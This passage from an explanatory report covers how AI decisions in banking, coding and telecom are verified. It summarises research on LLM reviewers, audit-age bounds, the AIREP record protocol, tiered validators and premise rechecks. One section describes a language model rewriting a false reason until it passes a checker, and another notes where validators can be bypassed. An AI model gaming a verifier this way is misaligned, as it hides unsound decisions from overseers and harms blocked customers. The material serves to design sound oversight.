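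Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six language models judge whether code changes by AI agents had solved the reported problem. In one set of cases, the models received an organised but unverified summary of the changes and possible gaps. In another, they also received verified evidence, the results of the official tests for each problem, and they did better.

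The researchers tested six models as reviewers on 122 held-out code changes, 90 of them defective. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective changes with the unverified summary but rejected 62% of the good ones. With the test results, it classified every change correctly. Five of the six models improved on both rates. The exception, Qwen-2.5-72B, caught many more defects but rejected slightly more good changes. Larger models weren't consistently better reviewers.

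These results are an upper bound, as the researchers say, because the reviewers saw results from the same official tests that determined which changes counted as defective. The reviewers only had to read the answer correctly. Some small models still wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. A program should read such results directly.

Without the official tests, the researchers had a language model write new ones and kept only those that failed on the old code. The resulting system caught 76% of the defective changes but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Only 30% of the changes that passed a generated test were acceptable, which is about the same share as in the whole set excluding empty submissions, so a pass was almost no evidence that a change was acceptable. A failure was somewhat more informative, since 82% of the changes that failed were defective,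 compared with roughly 70% overall.

The bank is better placed than these reviewers to check a payment count, because it can recount the payments from the log. But it may have no decisive test for a claim such as "the pattern is suspicious", and a longer list of concerns could simply make the judge reject more often.

### How audit results age

A sample describes the period it came from. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, built this into a rule for deciding when a fraud model may approve or block payments without human review. Staff audit a random selection of payments, but the true outcomes arrive later, for example through disputes. The model may act alone on a group of payments only if

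*U* + *L* × *a* ≤ *α*,

where *U* is an upper bound on the error rate from the audits, *a* is the average age of their results, *L* is an allowance for how much the error rate could have risen per day, and *α* is the highest acceptable rate.

In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the model could approve similar payments automatically if no allowance were made for change. However, the results were 15.21 days old on average. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day would add 0.152 points and raise the bound to 2.058%, so those payments would have to go back to analysts unless a narrower group qualified.

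In that dataset of online payments, the model could handle 84.4% of cases alone with no allowance, 53.0% with a daily allowance of 1% of the limit, and 5.4% with a daily allowance of 2.5%. For a dataset of bank account applications, Deng had expected all cases to return to human review at a monthly allowance of 10% of the limit, but 99.2% stayed automated because the audits had left so much room below the limit.

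The bank can't calculate *L* from its existing audits. Deng proves that no record of past outcomes can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate changes. In simulations where the true rate was slightly above the limit, an allowance half the necessary size led to wrong authorisations in up to 61% of runs, compared with at most 4% for the correct allowance.

More auditing doesn't always save work. In the online-payment data, auditing 5% of payments left people reviewing 27.0% of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because the audits took up the analysts' time.

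Deng simulated the audits on public data and measured wrong approvals and blocks, not wrong reasons, but the same arithmetic applies to the bank's sample of 300 passes. If the sample is 30 days old and the bank allows for the error rate rising by 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper bound on that rate rises from 0.99% to 1.29%. A new model or rule could change the rate suddenly, so the bank should take a fresh sample after every update.

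### "Missing" and "failed" are different results

Before anyone can act on a check that didn't pass, they need to know why it didn't. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a protocol for signed records of what AI systems decided and did, in which every check that compares the records returns one of five results. Applied to the blocked card, they could mean the following:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
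| Satisfied | The device's identifier first appeared three hours before the block |
| Failure | The log shows three payments, not five |
| Missing | Nobody supplied the log for those ten minutes |
| Not evaluated | The rule couldn't run because its identifier matches two different rules |
| Indeterminate | The log doesn't mark retries, so the count could be three, four or five |

The overall result is "failure" if any check fails. Otherwise it is "incomplete" if any check is missing, not evaluated or indeterminate, and "satisfied" if all checks are satisfied. The individual results stay in the record because an employee can't tell from "incomplete" alone whether to look for a log or ask for a judgement.

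In AIREP, a check that didn't run never counts as a pass. An independent developer's software for verifying AIREP records agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 test cases. In the remaining case, a signature check hadn't run because the signer's key was no longer valid, but the expected result was a pass. The developer's software returned "not evaluated", and Abak's published evidence attributes the disagreement to a mistake in the expected result.

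AIREP is experimental, and it doesn't establish that a record is true. Anyone with a valid key can sign a false statement.

### A wrong reason or a wrong decision

A decision can be right even if its stated reason is false. If the record lists five payments but the log has six, the bank's rule still requires the block. The rule sufficiency check separates such cases from unsound decisions, and the response depends on its result.

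| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The reason is false, but the supported facts require the same decision | Keep the decision, correct the reason, and tell anyone who received the false one |
| The supported facts don't justify the decision | Redo the decision; if the bank has already acted, reverse the action and notify the customer |
| Data are missing | Hold the action if possible, fetch the data, and run the check again |
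| The data are ambiguous, or the rule leaves a choice | Send the case to a person who can see the evidence and change the outcome |

Incorrect reasons must be corrected even when the decision stands. A US lender that refused a loan for good reasons but named the wrong ones still has to send an accurate notice. The bank should also look for other cases with the same fault. If retries inflated one customer's count, they have probably inflated others, including those of customers who never complained.

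When a bank reverses a decision, it needs evidence that the reversal took effect. AIREP keeps separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows it, the action and the observed effect. An employee may decide to unblock a card, and the system may send the instruction, but the card may still not work. The bank can close the case once the customer has received the notice and either a payment has gone through or the card's status has changed.

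### When waiting also does harm

Sometimes somebody has to act before the check can finish. A system *fails closed* if it withholds the action until the check succeeds, and *fails open* if it goes ahead anyway. Which of these protects the customer depends on the action. For example, failing closed holds up her money if the action is releasing a payment, but keeps her card working if the action is blocking it.

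The costs of both errors can help to settle the choice. Suppose releasing a fraudulent payment costs £500 and holding a genuine one for a day costs £20. Holding is cheaper on average if the probability of fraud, *p*, satisfies

500*p* > 20(1 − *p*),

which means *p* is above 3.8%. If the payment is a month's rent and the delay costs £200, the threshold rises to about 29%. The calculation works poorly when one of the outcomes is irreversible or hard to price, such as losing a home.

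*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes making the check stricter as the possible harm grows. Each action gets a score from six factors, including how much of the network it affects, which service depends on it and how easily staff can undo it. Actions with low scores go ahead with a log entry, and those in the next scoring band must stay within set ranges. A score of 9 to 12 requires one independent validator, and 13 or more requires several.

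In the main example, energy-saving software wants to switch off a mobile network cell because it has no traffic. That is true, but no other cell in the area provides emergency coverage. The score is 1 + 3 + (1.5 × 4) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13, so three validators examine the request, and all three must approve it because it affects an emergency service. One approves because there is no traffic, but the other two object, so the cell stays on.

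The score barely reached the highest level. If the software had been working under supervision instead of autonomously, the score would have been 12 and a single validator would have decided. If that validator had been the one that looked only at traffic, the cell would have been switched off.

If a single validator is uncertain or doesn't answer in time, the operator's policy can delay the action, reduce its scope or escalate it to a person. Reducing the scope is often a good compromise. For example, the bank could release a small payment and hold a large one.

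Other parts of the design can let decisions through without a full check. If too few validators respond to a request at the highest level, one validator can decide alone, so an outage weakens the check on the riskiest actions. A range check also counts as passed if nobody has defined a range. Under AIREP, that result would be "not evaluated". For decisions that can't wait, a lighter version checks only the ranges beforehand and looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. Sharma hasn't tested the design on a network.

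### Rewriting the reason until it passes

Some systems respond to a failed check by asking a language model to rewrite the reason, as the money-laundering verifier does. If only the text changes, an unsound decision remains, with a better-looking explanation. For example, the model could replace "five payments in ten minutes" with "unusual activity on the card", which is too vague to disprove by recounting the payments. The record would then pass the check, and the customer's card would stay blocked.

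Repeated attempts also weaken the checker. If each unsupported rewrite has an independent 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39.

In the worked case, about 116 of the 300 unsupported reasons would get through instead of 45. With ten attempts, the chance that an unsupported reason gets through rises to 80%. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that repeats the same false count will keep failing, but one that receives detailed error messages may sooner produce a false reason that the checker accepts. The bank should therefore measure the false acceptance rate of the whole retry loop, and keep the rejected drafts so that an auditor can count the attempts.

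Rewriting can help only if the fault is in something the model wrote. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a file that the checker can't read. If the agent wrote the file, the agent should get the error message and try again. If the file is the checker's own reference data, rewriting can't repair it, so the process should stop. The two errors look identical, so the designer has to record in advance who is responsible for each file.

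The loop also needs a limit that covers the entire run. If a later step can send work back to an earlier one and reset its attempt count, the two steps can keep restarting each other forever. With a limit of *R* restarts for the run, the total number of attempts can't exceed (*R* + 1) times the sum of the steps' own limits. For example, three steps with three attempts each and two restarts could make at most 27 attempts.

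A safer repair is for the bank to recount the payments, rerun the rule, change the decision if necessary, and only then have the model describe the result.

### Checking again before acting

A decision can pass every check and then become unjustified while it waits for approval. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund depends on five *typed premises*, which are conditions that software can test again: the order arrived, it was defective, nobody has refunded it, the amount is within the limit, and the agent has authority to refund it. An auditor may find the model's free-text rationale useful, but it can't be used to authorise the payment.

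| Change while the refund waits | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the item wasn't defective | Plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

A system that started again after every change would avoid the invalid refunds but would also discard the valid ones. Testing only the affected premises avoids both errors. If the software can't test a premise that concerns authority, safety or an irreversible action, it doesn't go ahead with the decision.

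Unlike this test, the test for factual support uses the data as they stood at the original decision. An employee who reviews the blocked card the next morning needs both tests, using the evening's data to judge whether the block was justified then and the current data to decide whether it should continue.

The limit could still change between the test and the payment. In a staged example, the payment system confirmed that the order hadn't changed but didn't check the refund policy, and it paid all 100 refunds although the policy no longer allowed them. When the system had to confirm the policy's version as part of the same step, it paid none.

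The software gave the intended response in all 210,000 runs of the main test. But these runs repeated just 15 situations, and the developers' own rules defined the right answers, so the result shows only that the software works as designed. The method also depends on people listing every premise. When the researchers randomly removed the link to the one critical premise in 10% of cases, the software allowed about 10% of the invalid actions. The bank's fraud engine had a similar gap because its device-age condition assumed that the customer hadn't reinstalled the app, and nobody had listed that assumption as something to check.
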